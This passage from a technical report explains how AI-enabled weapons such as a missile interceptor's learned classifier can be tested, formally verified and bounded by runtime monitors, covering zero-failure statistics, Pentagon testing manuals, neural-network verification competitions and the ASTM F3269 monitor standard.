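The rule also applies separately to each group with its own limit. If gliders make up 2 percent of crewed aircraft, a random sample of 299 encounters will contain about six gliders. A classifier that mistakes 30 percent of gliders for drones would get all six right about 12 percent of the time. To check the classifier against the 1 percent limit for gliders, testers need 299 encounters with gliders.

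### Live shots and the limits of testing

Missile programs fire far fewer live shots than the table requires. THAAD, a US Army system that destroys ballistic missiles by colliding with them, made 16 intercepts in 16 attempts between 2006 and 2019, by the US Missile Defense Agency's count. Solving the rule for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

At 95 percent confidence, the perfect record is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to 17 percent. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, which protects the United States against long-range missiles, attempted about 20 intercepts between 1999 and 2023 and succeeded in a little over half. Such live tests also provide almost no evidence about unintended engagements, because test ranges keep other aircraft away.

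Combat provides more trials, and the Pentagon intends to use the results. According to an October 2026 letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which autonomous systems the department expands. Combat is a realistic test of whether a weapon hits its targets, but a poor way to estimate how often it hits the wrong thing, because nobody may be able to examine the wreckage and each such error may kill someone.

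Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot establish very small failure rates for any software. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considers flight software that must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the zero-failure rule, showing this takes about 3 billion hours without failure, or some 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than 300 years.

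Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. Experiments had found that such programs often fail on the same inputs, and confirming by testing that their failures are independent would take about as long as testing the whole system.

In the interceptor example, the designers take the same shortcut by assuming that the classifier and the safeguard fail independently. Testing each against its own 1 percent limit takes only 299 encounters, while confirming directly that both fail together in no more than 0.01 percent of encounters would take 29,956. Because the assumption replaces so much testing, the designers need a good physical reason for it.

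Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a system has run for some time without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. For separate trials, if every failure rate was equally likely at the start, the probability that n successes will be followed by n more is (n + 1)/(2n + 1). For THAAD's 16 successes, that is 17/33, or 52 percent. Expecting a much longer run requires other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini found that none of the usual kinds, such as a good development process or experience with similar products, was strong enough to support the most extreme claims of reliability.

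Both papers imply that testing cannot show that such software meets the limit, though they do not imply that it is unsafe. For a learned seeker, a limit of 1 percent can therefore be tested, while testing a limit of 0.01 percent takes far more trials. A claim to meet a limit of one in a million has to rest on an argument about the design of the whole weapon.

### The Pentagon's manual for testing AI

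The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) describes how the armed forces should operationally test systems that contain AI. It took effect on December 9, 2024, and applies to missile defense as well as ordinary purchases. It calls for statistical rigor but sets no number of trials and, like Directive 3000.09, no error rate.

The manual requires a plan for four sets of data:

- Training data, real or simulated, which developers use to train the network and nobody may use to judge its performance in operation.
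- Validation data, which developers use to compare versions of the network and adjust the training settings. This use of "validation" is peculiar to machine learning and does not mean checking that the system serves its real purpose.
- Test data, on which developers and testers both measure the finished network. These may come from the same source as the training data.
- Independent test data, which testers withhold from the developers. They share no examples with the other sets and must represent real operations, including conditions that the training data lacked and faulty inputs.

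Withholding data prevents developers from adjusting a network, even unintentionally, to suit the test. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of the classifier, each with a true error rate of 1 percent, and tests each on 299 fresh encounters. Each version has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. If the team submits that version and reports only its result, the stated confidence does not hold. Withheld data can likewise become a less reliable test if developers learn the result after each attempt, which is a good reason for the manual's instruction to enlarge the set over time.

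Testers may examine the network alone but must also examine it inside the complete system. Testing it alone is fast and shows which errors come from the network. Testing it in the weapon can expose errors that arise when developers compress the network to fit the onboard computer or when another component supplies bad data. According to the manual, training twice on the same data can produce different networks, so testers cannot carry results over from one network to another, although they can replay recorded encounters cheaply.

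The test strategy must include a "model card", a short document giving the network's intended use, limitations and measured performance in various conditions. A useful card for the interceptor would give separate error rates for airliners, helicopters and gliders in clear air and haze, and note that the data contained no balloons. A similar "data card" records how the team collected and labeled the data. The value of both cards depends on whether testers can check them, so the Department of Defense also requires program managers to give testers access to the training data and the network's technical specifications.

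The manual focuses on networks that learn from labeled examples and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. Directive 3000.09 would still require testing of guidance software trained by reinforcement learning, but the manual does not cover how to do it. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, described the manual as "an initial starting point" for developing good practice.

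The 2024 edition of the manual is the latest found as of early December 2026. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* has entries from 2026 but lists no change since December 2024 to the instruction that the manual implements. This is only indirect evidence, since the manual could change without the instruction changing.

### Advice for developmental testers

Two guidebooks from 2025 give non-binding advice on the earlier, developmental stage. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) acknowledges that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components". It recommends adding mathematical analysis to physical trials and involving testers from the beginning of development, when they can still object to untestable requirements. Like the manual, it leaves a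 full treatment of reinforcement learning and generative AI for later.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) advises testers to begin with single components, such as a target detector and its camera, and work up to the complete system. Testers first run large batches of cheap tests to find where the system nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. They can then use their few expensive trials on the conditions in between, where the outcome is uncertain.

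Testing mostly difficult encounters is an efficient way to learn about a system, but the classifier's error rate will be higher in those tests than in service. The guidebook recommends combining different kinds of evidence in one structured argument, since no single method can produce enough. This is sensible, although the guidebook gives no formula for deciding when the combined evidence is sufficient.

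The Pentagon's binding policies still only partly reflect such advice. In December 2025, MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reported that congressional auditors had compared those policies with leading companies' practices. The auditors found that policies for the programs that account for most weapons spending largely omitted repeated testing during development and the use of detailed digital models. The department fully accepted 7 of the auditors' 13 recommendations.

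### Simulation and real hardware

Testers use several kinds of simulation to get more trials than live shots allow. In the simplest kind, both the weapon and its environment are software. According to the guidebook on autonomous systems, such a simulation can run faster than real time and cover trillions of scenarios. In a processor-in-the-loop test, the software runs on the actual onboard computer, which shows whether it makes decisions in time. Hardware-in-the-loop testing also includes physical parts of the weapon. For example, testers can mount a real seeker in a laboratory, project a moving infrared scene in front of it, and let a computer change the scene as the simulated missile turns.

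Live trials can also include simulated elements. A real interceptor's seeker might track a real drone while a computer adds a simulated airliner to the seeker's data. This lets testers study a dangerous encounter without endangering passengers, but how much they learn depends on how accurately the model represents an airliner. For the F-35 fighter, DOT&E relied on a simulator for scenarios with dense enemy defenses that testers could not reproduce in open air.

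Test methods trade realism for quantity. A software simulation can run millions of encounters because it simplifies haze, sensor noise and aircraft motion. A live flight includes all of these but might provide only one encounter an hour. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organizations, warns that testing can require more data than anyone can feasibly collect. That makes simulation attractive, but testers still need the missing real data.

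Before relying on a simulation, engineers verify that its code implements the intended model and validate the model against reality. An official then accredits it for a stated use. To validate a simulator for the interceptor, engineers could record real encounters, recreate each one in the simulator, and run the classifier on both versions. They should compare the classifier's decisions as well as the images, because simulated images that look convincing to a person may differ from real ones in ways that affect a network. The guidebook also advises comparing the spread of results as well as their average. A simulator could match the average miss distance but never produce the occasional large miss that occurs in real encounters.

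The zero-failure rule also limits what validation can establish. A real mistake either also occurs in the simulation or is a case where the simulation and reality disagree, so

real error rate ≤ simulated error rate + rate of disagreement

Suppose the classifier makes no mistakes in 10 million simulated encounters, and the simulator agrees with reality in all 30 real encounters that engineers recreated. The error rate in simulation is almost certainly tiny. But at 95 percent confidence, the simulator could still disagree with reality in up to 9.5 percent of encounters, and the classifier's real error rate could be nearly as high. Another 10 million simulated encounters would not lower that limit, but 299 agreements with no disagreements would lower it to 1 percent. To claim a lower error rate than the comparisons support, engineers need reasons to trust the simulator in conditions they have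 not compared, such as well-tested physics of how haze absorbs infrared light.

Testers can also pool simulated and real results statistically. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes research for the Pentagon's test office on Bayesian methods that combine data from contractors, simulations, developmental tests and operational tests. A common approach is to discount the less realistic data. If testers count each simulated encounter as a tenth of a real one, 2,000 simulated encounters without a mistake count as 200 real ones, and testers need 99 more real ones to reach 299. If they count each as a hundredth, the simulated encounters count as 20, and testers need 279 more. The conclusion depends heavily on the discount, so testers should justify and fix it before they see the results.

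A developer's own simulator may share the assumptions that went into the network's training images. If both the simulator and the images omit sun glare, the network will do well in simulation but badly on a sunny day. The guidebook recommends independent simulators owned by the government. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) calls on the Pentagon to give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools so that each program does not have to build its own.

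### Searching for failures and estimating their rate

Testers may want to find failures so that developers can correct them, or to estimate how often failures will occur. A search for failures works best if it concentrates on difficult cases. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook recommends automated searches that use early results to choose the next simulated scenario and so locate the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior. If a search of 1,000 scenarios finds 40 in which the classifier mistakes a helicopter for a drone, developers can use those 40 to improve the classifier, but 4 percent is not an estimate of its error rate because the search favored difficult scenarios.

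For an estimate, testers need to know how often each kind of scene will occur in service, which engineers call the operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed a method that uses this profile. Two of the authors worked at the British defense ministry's research laboratory. The method divides the possible images into small groups, or cells, whose members should all have the same correct label. It estimates how often images from each cell will occur and what share of them the network gets wrong, then adds up the results:

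probability of error = Σ (frequency of cell i × error rate in cell i)

Their main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other equipment. Its network has to recognize six objects, including a pipe, a gas tank and the cage where the vehicle docks. The team collected training images in a large simulated pool and ran test missions in a simulated tank of a different size. Each image consisted of 196,608 numbers, far too many to divide into cells, so another network compressed each image to eight numbers. The team then sampled cells, made small random changes to the images in them, and measured how often the recognition network made mistakes.

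The numerical results are clearest for two networks that the team trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. The network with ordinary training misclassified 8.5 percent of its test images, and the one trained on deliberately altered images misclassified 16.3 percent. The new method reversed the ranking, with estimated error probabilities of about 32 percent for the ordinary network and 10 percent for the other. A buyer who looked only at test scores would have chosen the network that was much more sensitive to small changes.

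The estimates are more useful for comparing networks than for predicting errors in service. The second network's estimate is lower than its test error, which suggests that the two measure different things. The method assumes that the images the team collected represent those the system will encounter, and that small variations within each cell are equally likely. The second assumption does not hold for fog. For a weapon, an estimate would also be valid only for an assumed mix of enemy targets and tactics.

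Dong and colleagues also tested a physical ground robot that recognizes five traffic signs. After robustness training on altered images, the network's average precision, a standard score for detecting and classifying objects, fell from 0.99 to 0.80 on the test images, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. They concluded that such a large loss of ordinary accuracy could make the robot less reliable overall. Developers therefore still need to measure the effect of robustness training on the system that will use it.

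### When conditions change

A change in the mix of scenes can push a classifier over its limit even if its performance in each kind of scene stays the same. Imagine that the interceptor's classifier errs in 0.2 percent of encounters in clear air and 4 percent in haze. At a base with haze 10 percent of the time, its overall error rate is

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.58%

At a base that is hazy half the time, the rate is 2.1 percent, more than twice the limit. Testers who recorded the weather for each encounter can calculate this without new trials. They cannot do the same for smoke from a burning refinery if they never tested in smoke, because they have no error rate for it.

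Test conditions can change even when researchers try to keep them the same. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two well-known collections of labeled images, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. When they ran a wide range of existing networks on the new images, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) attributed most of the ImageNet drop to a subtle bias in how the new images had been selected, leaving about 3.6 points unexplained.

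That correction makes the networks look better, but it also suggests that testing is more difficult than it seemed, because careful researchers who were trying to reproduce a test set made it noticeably harder without realizing it. For a classifier with a 1 percent limit, an unexplained change of even one percentage point could decide whether it passes. The figures come from ordinary photographs and older networks, so they do not transfer to an infrared seeker, but weapon testers face larger changes and have less data to detect them with.

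The manual therefore extends testing into service. Testers must make it possible to detect in good time any "data drift", a gradual change in a system's inputs. They must also support ways to return to an earlier version of the network or a safer mode if performance becomes a problem. A base's interceptors rarely fly, but a seeker on the ground can observe passing air traffic every day, and air-traffic records can supply the correct labels. With ten crewed aircraft a day, an error rate of 0.4 percent produces a mistake about every 25 days, and a rate of 2 percent produces one about every 5 days. The crew would need several weeks of records to distinguish between these rates. A missile that stays in a sealed container until launch would collect no such records, so its maintainers would have to test the network on new images from other sources.

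Kapusta and colleagues recommend repeating the checks periodically or after particular events, such as a change in the environment, but it is uncertain how widely programs will do so. In October 2026, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reported that congressional auditors had surveyed officials from 10 military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was fielded. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

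Tests must also cover adversarial inputs, which an opponent creates to mislead a network. The manual requires these tests as part of live fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how effective its weapons are. The zero-failure rule cannot give an error rate for adversarial inputs because an opponent does not choose them at random. Testers can report only which kinds of manipulation the system withstood and when.

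### Whether the figures ask too much

A program manager might object that nobody fired 30,000 missiles to approve older seekers, and that no gunner has to identify 299 aircraft without a mistake before going on duty. Older software and people also make serious errors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's conventional software classified the aircraft as missiles, and the crews did not correct it in time. Patriot batteries fired fewer than 50 missiles in the whole campaign, so a limit of one crewed aircraft per million launches is very strict by comparison. If a learned classifier would make fewer such mistakes, delaying it until it meets that limit could lead to more deaths.

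The objection is a good reason to set the limit by comparison with the existing alternative. Dong and colleagues suggest basing the underwater vehicle's safety target on the average performance of divers and remote operators, and the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook also recommends human performance as a benchmark. If trained gunners mistake crewed aircraft for drones in 1 percent of encounters, testers can check whether a classifier meets that standard with 299 encounters. But someone must first measure the gunners' error rate, preferably on the same encounters. Dong and colleagues found that a lack of data on human performance could prevent the comparison, and the guidebook notes that suitable human standards do not always exist.

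It is a weaker argument for accepting fewer trials for a given limit on the failure rate. The number of trials needed to demonstrate that limit is the same for a gunner, an old missile and a neural network, and live shots of the older missiles did not demonstrate very low failure rates either. Engineers had other grounds for confidence in those missiles because they could predict from the code how the missiles would behave between the tested conditions. Many older missiles also relied on a person to identify the target, so their seekers only had to follow it. A classifier that identifies the target needs evidence for a task those seekers never performed.

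Gunners are also less likely than copies of the network to all make the same mistake. They share training and can share misconceptions, but they differ in eyesight, experience and caution, and one who makes a mistake can warn the others. A flaw in the network is in every copy of the interceptor, so a single unfamiliar type of aircraft could cause the same error throughout the stock on the same day. Two systems with the same average error rate can therefore carry different risks. A fair comparison with human operators would limit both the average error rate and the rate for each type of aircraft, with enough trials to check every limit.

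## Mathematical proof about neural networks

Testing shows what a network does with the inputs that testers chose. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried, however rare they are. Engineers define a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and a program tries to establish that

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

where f is the network with its weights frozen. The program may prove the statement, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output is outside Y), or run out of time. The method depends on someone being able to write down both sets.

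### A small case by hand

Units that replace negative values with zero are called ReLU units, and ReLU(x) = max(0, x). A tiny network with two such units might compute

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose x can be any number from 0 to 2, and y must never exceed 1. The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest possible values at each step. ReLU(x) is between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) is between 0 and 1. The lowest possible difference is therefore 0 − 1 = −1 and the highest is 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because they allow the first unit to output 2 while the second outputs 0. That cannot happen, since both units depend on the same x.

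An exact calculation splits the problem at x = 1, where the second unit switches on. For x from 0 to 1, the second unit outputs zero, so y = x, which ranges from 0 to 1. For x from 1 to 2, both units pass their inputs through, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range of y is 0 to 1, so the requirement holds. The calculation also has to keep the linear formulas so that the two x terms cancel, because interval bounds on the upper half would still allow y to reach 2.

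Exact proof takes a lot of computation because each ReLU unit can be on or off, so n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Two units have up to four, and 300 units have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In the example, x is never negative, so the first unit never switches and only two combinations remain. Verification tools save time in the same way. They use quickly computed bounds to find units that cannot switch, and consider the on and off cases separately only for the others. This often works well, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids explosive growth in computing time in the worst case.

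### The ACAS Xu networks

Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could. Katz and colleagues tried it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. Developers were exploring a replacement made of 45 networks that needed less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network had 300 ReLU units in six layers. It took five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scored five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

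One property required that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This meant a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a bearing within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, nearly opposite courses, and speeds of at least 960 feet per second. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks the property applied to, in just under 8 hours in total. The proof covers every combination of values within those limits, but not, for example, an aircraft 2,000 feet away.

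Another property applied when the aircraft were far apart vertically and the previous advisory was a weak left turn. The network then had to repeat that advisory or advise "clear of conflict". After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. Simulations had already revealed the same fault, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

Some violations pointed to a problem with the requirement instead. One property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behavior was later judged acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. Five other checks ran out of time.

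### What current tools can prove

Developers compare their verification tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP, which still uses the ACAS Xu networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools completed all 186 ACAS Xu checks within the limit of 116 seconds each, including the five that Reluplex could not finish. The table gives the results of the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, on selected benchmarks.

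| Network | Checks | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

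Network size is less of an obstacle than it was in 2017. VGG16 has 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But the checks on image networks cover much less of what the network might encounter. A typical image check covers slight changes to one picture, while an ACAS Xu check can cover a whole range of encounters between aircraft. In the checks on the vision transformers, each pixel value could change by at most one part in 255.

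A network can test well and still fail even these narrow checks. Two of the three traffic-sign classifiers were more than 95 percent accurate on German test images, yet α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in most of the checks, and no tool proved that a classifier passed any of them.

The tools can also be wrong. The organizers penalized the winner for one incorrect result and fourth-placed NeuralSAT for 94. Second-placed Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, had no penalties. However, the organizers generally detect a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks, 77 more than the winner. These proofs may all be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which a standard search found counterexamples, so a mistake could easily have gone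 unnoticed.

An official who relies on a proof about a weapon should ask for one that a separate, simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

### When a network steers a vehicle

The ACAS Xu proofs concern one advisory at a time. They do not establish that two aircraft will stay apart, because following one advisory changes the situation the network responds to next. Closed-loop verification covers the whole sequence. A verification tool starts with a set of possible positions and speeds and bounds the commands the network could give anywhere in that set. It then uses the vehicle's equations of motion to calculate a new set containing every state the vehicle could reach by the next command. It repeats these steps until the end of the stated period and checks that none of the sets overlaps an unsafe region.

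The calculated sets usually have to be larger than the true ones, and the excess carries over into the next step. If each step made the set 10 percent too wide, after 50 steps it would be about 117 times as wide as the true set. A tool may then fail to prove that a safe controller is safe.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of closed-loop tools, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. One benchmark is VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu in which nine small networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above another aircraft and is descending toward the other's altitude. The networks give an advisory every second, and the vertical gap must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds.

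Tools proved that the requirement holds if the aircraft starts out descending at 19.5 feet per second, and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. At 22.5 feet per second, the requirement holds if the pilot always chooses the middle of the accelerations that the benchmark allows, but not if the pilot always chooses the least helpful one. Each result took less than half a second to compute.

The violations do not necessarily mean that the networks gave bad advice. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the other one, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and the pilot immediately applies the strongest upward acceleration in the benchmark, a third of gravity, or 10.73 feet per second squared. After two seconds the gap is

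129 − 2 × 25.5 + ½ × 10.73 × 2² ≈ 99.5 feet

From that starting point, no advisory could have kept the gap above 100 feet. The aircraft would still be 23 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so this violation is not a near collision. Whether such a result is evidence for or against the network's safety depends on exactly what the formal requirement specifies.

Results on the other aerospace benchmarks were mixed. One benchmark required proof that a quadrotor drone, modeled with 12 variables, would reach a target altitude band and stay there. One tool proved this in 33 seconds and another in 58 minutes, while a third could prove it only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide. Three tools quickly found that a controller for a simplified airplane violated its requirement. No tool could prove or disprove the requirement for a spacecraft-docking benchmark, although simulations looked safe.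 The controllers in the competition had at most a thousand units each, far fewer than the image networks that tools can analyze in isolation.

How developers train a controller can greatly affect how long it takes to verify. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, one tool took 412 seconds to verify a controller with ordinary training and about 2 seconds to verify one whose training included uncertainty about the robot's state.

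Every closed-loop proof depends on the model of the system being controlled. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller met its requirement when it updated its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, assumed continuous updates and found a violation. Both results can be correct because they concern different models. A proof about a missile's flight control would apply only to the mass, aerodynamics, delays and wind in the model, so engineers would still need flight tests to check those assumptions.

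### Why recognition is hard to specify

To prove that the interceptor's classifier never mistakes a crewed aircraft for a drone, engineers would need a set X of all images that show a crewed aircraft. Nobody can define that set as conditions on pixels. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) says that if people could define correctness precisely, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore". *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a tool for specifying and verifying learned software, says that such specifications are often impractical, if not impossible, for images and text.

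Researchers usually prove local robustness, which means that the network's label for one image stays the same when each pixel changes by a small amount, such as one part in 255. If the network has labeled a helicopter as a drone, the proof shows only that it will keep making that mistake when the image changes slightly. Even if the label is right, the proof covers very little, because many pixels change by much more than that when a helicopter turns or moves behind haze.

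Training a network to withstand larger changes can make it less accurate, as it did for the robot that Dong and colleagues tested. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to be provably robust on the CIFAR-10 photographs. One network classified 83.5 percent of test images correctly. For 66 percent of the images, a tool could prove that the answer was correct and would remain so if each pixel changed by up to 2 parts in 255. A network of the same type trained for changes of up to 8 parts in 255 classified only 57 percent correctly, with proofs for 35 percent. That accuracy would be too low for a missile seeker, even if its robustness were proven.

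Local robustness proofs have an advantage over random testing when there is an opponent, because they cover deliberately chosen input changes as well as accidental ones. But an opponent is not limited to the small changes the proof covers.

Proofs around recorded images also do not give an error rate. Even if engineers proved robustness around 10,000 images of crewed aircraft, most images a seeker might record would lie outside the small regions the proofs cover. Engineers would still have to test the classifier on independent encounters to check whether it meets its 1 percent limit.

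Some researchers avoid having to specify images by training a second network to generate them from a few numbers. VNN-COMP includes a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using such generated images. Two of its inputs describe the aircraft's position and heading, and two describe variations in the scene. With only four inputs to cover, nine tools completed all 60 checks. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) takes a similar approach to driving.

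These proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce, so if it never produces glare on a wet runway, they do not cover that case. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) notes that earlier work on simplified models of perception does not, and often cannot, prove that a model of a real object detector is conservative with respect to physical reality. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) instead estimates the probability that an aircraft using Boeing's TaxiNet perception network will stray too far from the runway's centerline. This estimate may be more useful than a proof about unrealistic images, but like any statistical result, it depends on representative data.

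### Moving the network to the onboard computer

A proof about the network that developers trained may not apply to the compressed version they install on the weapon. In the small example, suppose that rounding changes the weight on the second unit from 1 to 0.9:

y = ReLU(x) − 0.9 × ReLU(x − 1)

At x = 2, y is now 1.1, so the proof that y never exceeds 1 no longer holds. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) warns that numerical differences between computers can break formal guarantees when developers move a network to embedded hardware. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that existing tools verify the wrong network because they prove bounds on the full-precision version instead of the deployed one.

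Differences can arise even if the weights stay the same, because computers round the result of each calculation. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Real computers keep many more digits, but a network performs millions of additions, and different processors may do them in different orders. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) concludes that nobody can verify a floating-point network without knowing the order of all its operations.

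Engineers could try to verify the installed software directly, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that general software verifiers do not scale well to large networks. Compressed networks that use whole numbers avoid some rounding problems. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that verifying compressed networks against the usual linear requirements is in the same broad class of difficulty as verifying idealized ones. Better verification tools are therefore a realistic aim.

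Engineers can also leave a margin. If the requirement in the example were that y must not exceed 1.2, they could prove that the original network's output never exceeds 1 and that the compressed network's output differs from it by at most 0.1. Together, the proofs would show that the compressed network's output never exceeds 1.1, which meets the requirement. The specification format that VNN-COMP introduced in 2026 can describe several networks in one property, so engineers can now state this kind of comparison in a standard form.

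### Which weapon functions suit proof

Proof suits learned functions that have a few physically meaningful inputs and a limit that an engineer can write down. For example, a learned part of a weapon's flight control might take in speeds and angles and have to keep its commands within what the airframe can withstand. A learned function that decides when to break off might have to do so whenever the weapon is within a stated distance of its area's boundary. The results on ACAS Xu, VerticalCAS and the quadrotor show that tools can sometimes determine whether a controller meets such a requirement, but only if the controller is small. If ordinary code can enforce the limit, it is usually the better choice and will also be easier to verify by proof.

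For such functions, proof could replace some of the code analysis that MIL-STD-882E requires at its highest level of rigor, which reviewers cannot do by reading a network's weights. Proof also helps with retraining because, although new weights invalidate the old proofs, engineers can rerun the checks automatically. Repeating all 186 ACAS Xu checks would take at most six hours under the competition's time limits, and the leading tools finished many of them in a few seconds.

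Mathematical proof is poorly suited to image recognition because engineers cannot specify the relevant images. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, a 2024 experience report, found that input regions are hard to specify except in simple problems with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, so verification usually covers only the areas around available data points. The 2025 and 2026 results have extended these local proofs to much larger networks but have not solved the specification problem. Seeker developers can still use verification tools to find images whose labels change too easily and add similar images to the training data.

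## Onboard monitors and fixed limits

Engineers can limit the effects of a recognition network's errors by adding a runtime monitor, a simpler program that they can verify by conventional methods. The monitor checks the vehicle many times a second during flight. If a check fails, a verified fallback takes over from the learned component.

### The parts of a monitored system

ASTM wrote F3269, the civil standard for such monitors, with unmanned aircraft in mind. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), places four verified parts around the unverified function. An input manager checks the sensor data, for example by rejecting a compass heading above 360 degrees or comparing measurements that should agree. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behavior with a threshold. A recovery function produces safe commands, such as a turn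 away from a boundary. A switch gives control of the aircraft to either the unverified function or the recovery function, never both.

The design has an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross and a trigger threshold inside it. When the aircraft crosses the threshold, the recovery function takes over. It may bring the aircraft back inside the threshold and return control, or hold it safely between the threshold and the outer limit for the rest of the flight. If the aircraft crosses the outer limit, the whole system has failed.

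A safety assessment determines how rigorously developers must verify the four parts, based on the harm the unverified function could cause. Developers can retrain a network after certification with less new paperwork, because the safety argument depends mainly on the parts they did not change. ASTM warns developers not to use a monitor to make up for a badly designed function.

The unverified function that a monitor overrides can also be a person. Air Force F-16s carry an automatic system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The pilot may be unconscious or disoriented, so the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

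### Choosing when to switch

Suppose an unarmed drone has to stay inside a boundary and is flying straight at it at 50 meters per second. Half a second passes between a position measurement and the start of a turn, and the drone covers 25 meters in that time. It travels another 200 meters toward the boundary before the turn brings it parallel. Its navigation system may also be wrong by up to 25 meters. The monitor must therefore act when the measured distance to the boundary falls to

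50 × 0.5 + 200 + 25 = 250 meters

This margin takes up much of the drone's permitted area. In a square 2 kilometers on each side, a 250-meter margin along every edge leaves a central square 1.5 kilometers on each side, or 56 percent of the area. If poor satellite reception raises the position error to 125 meters, the margin grows to 350 meters and the central square shrinks to 42 percent of the area.

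Flying faster also takes more space, because the radius of a turn at a given bank angle grows with the square of the speed. At 60 meters per second, the same turn needs 288 meters instead of 200, and the total margin is 343 meters.

A monitor that also considers direction wastes less space. A drone flying parallel to the boundary is in no immediate danger of crossing it, so the monitor can let it continue much closer to the edge. However, this monitor is more complicated and takes more work to verify.

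ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. It recommends, but does not require, a threshold that keeps false alarms acceptably rare. It also advises against switching control rapidly back and forth. The drone's designers could prevent this by having the monitor take control 250 meters from the boundary and return it only at 300 meters.

### Proving that the fallback will still work

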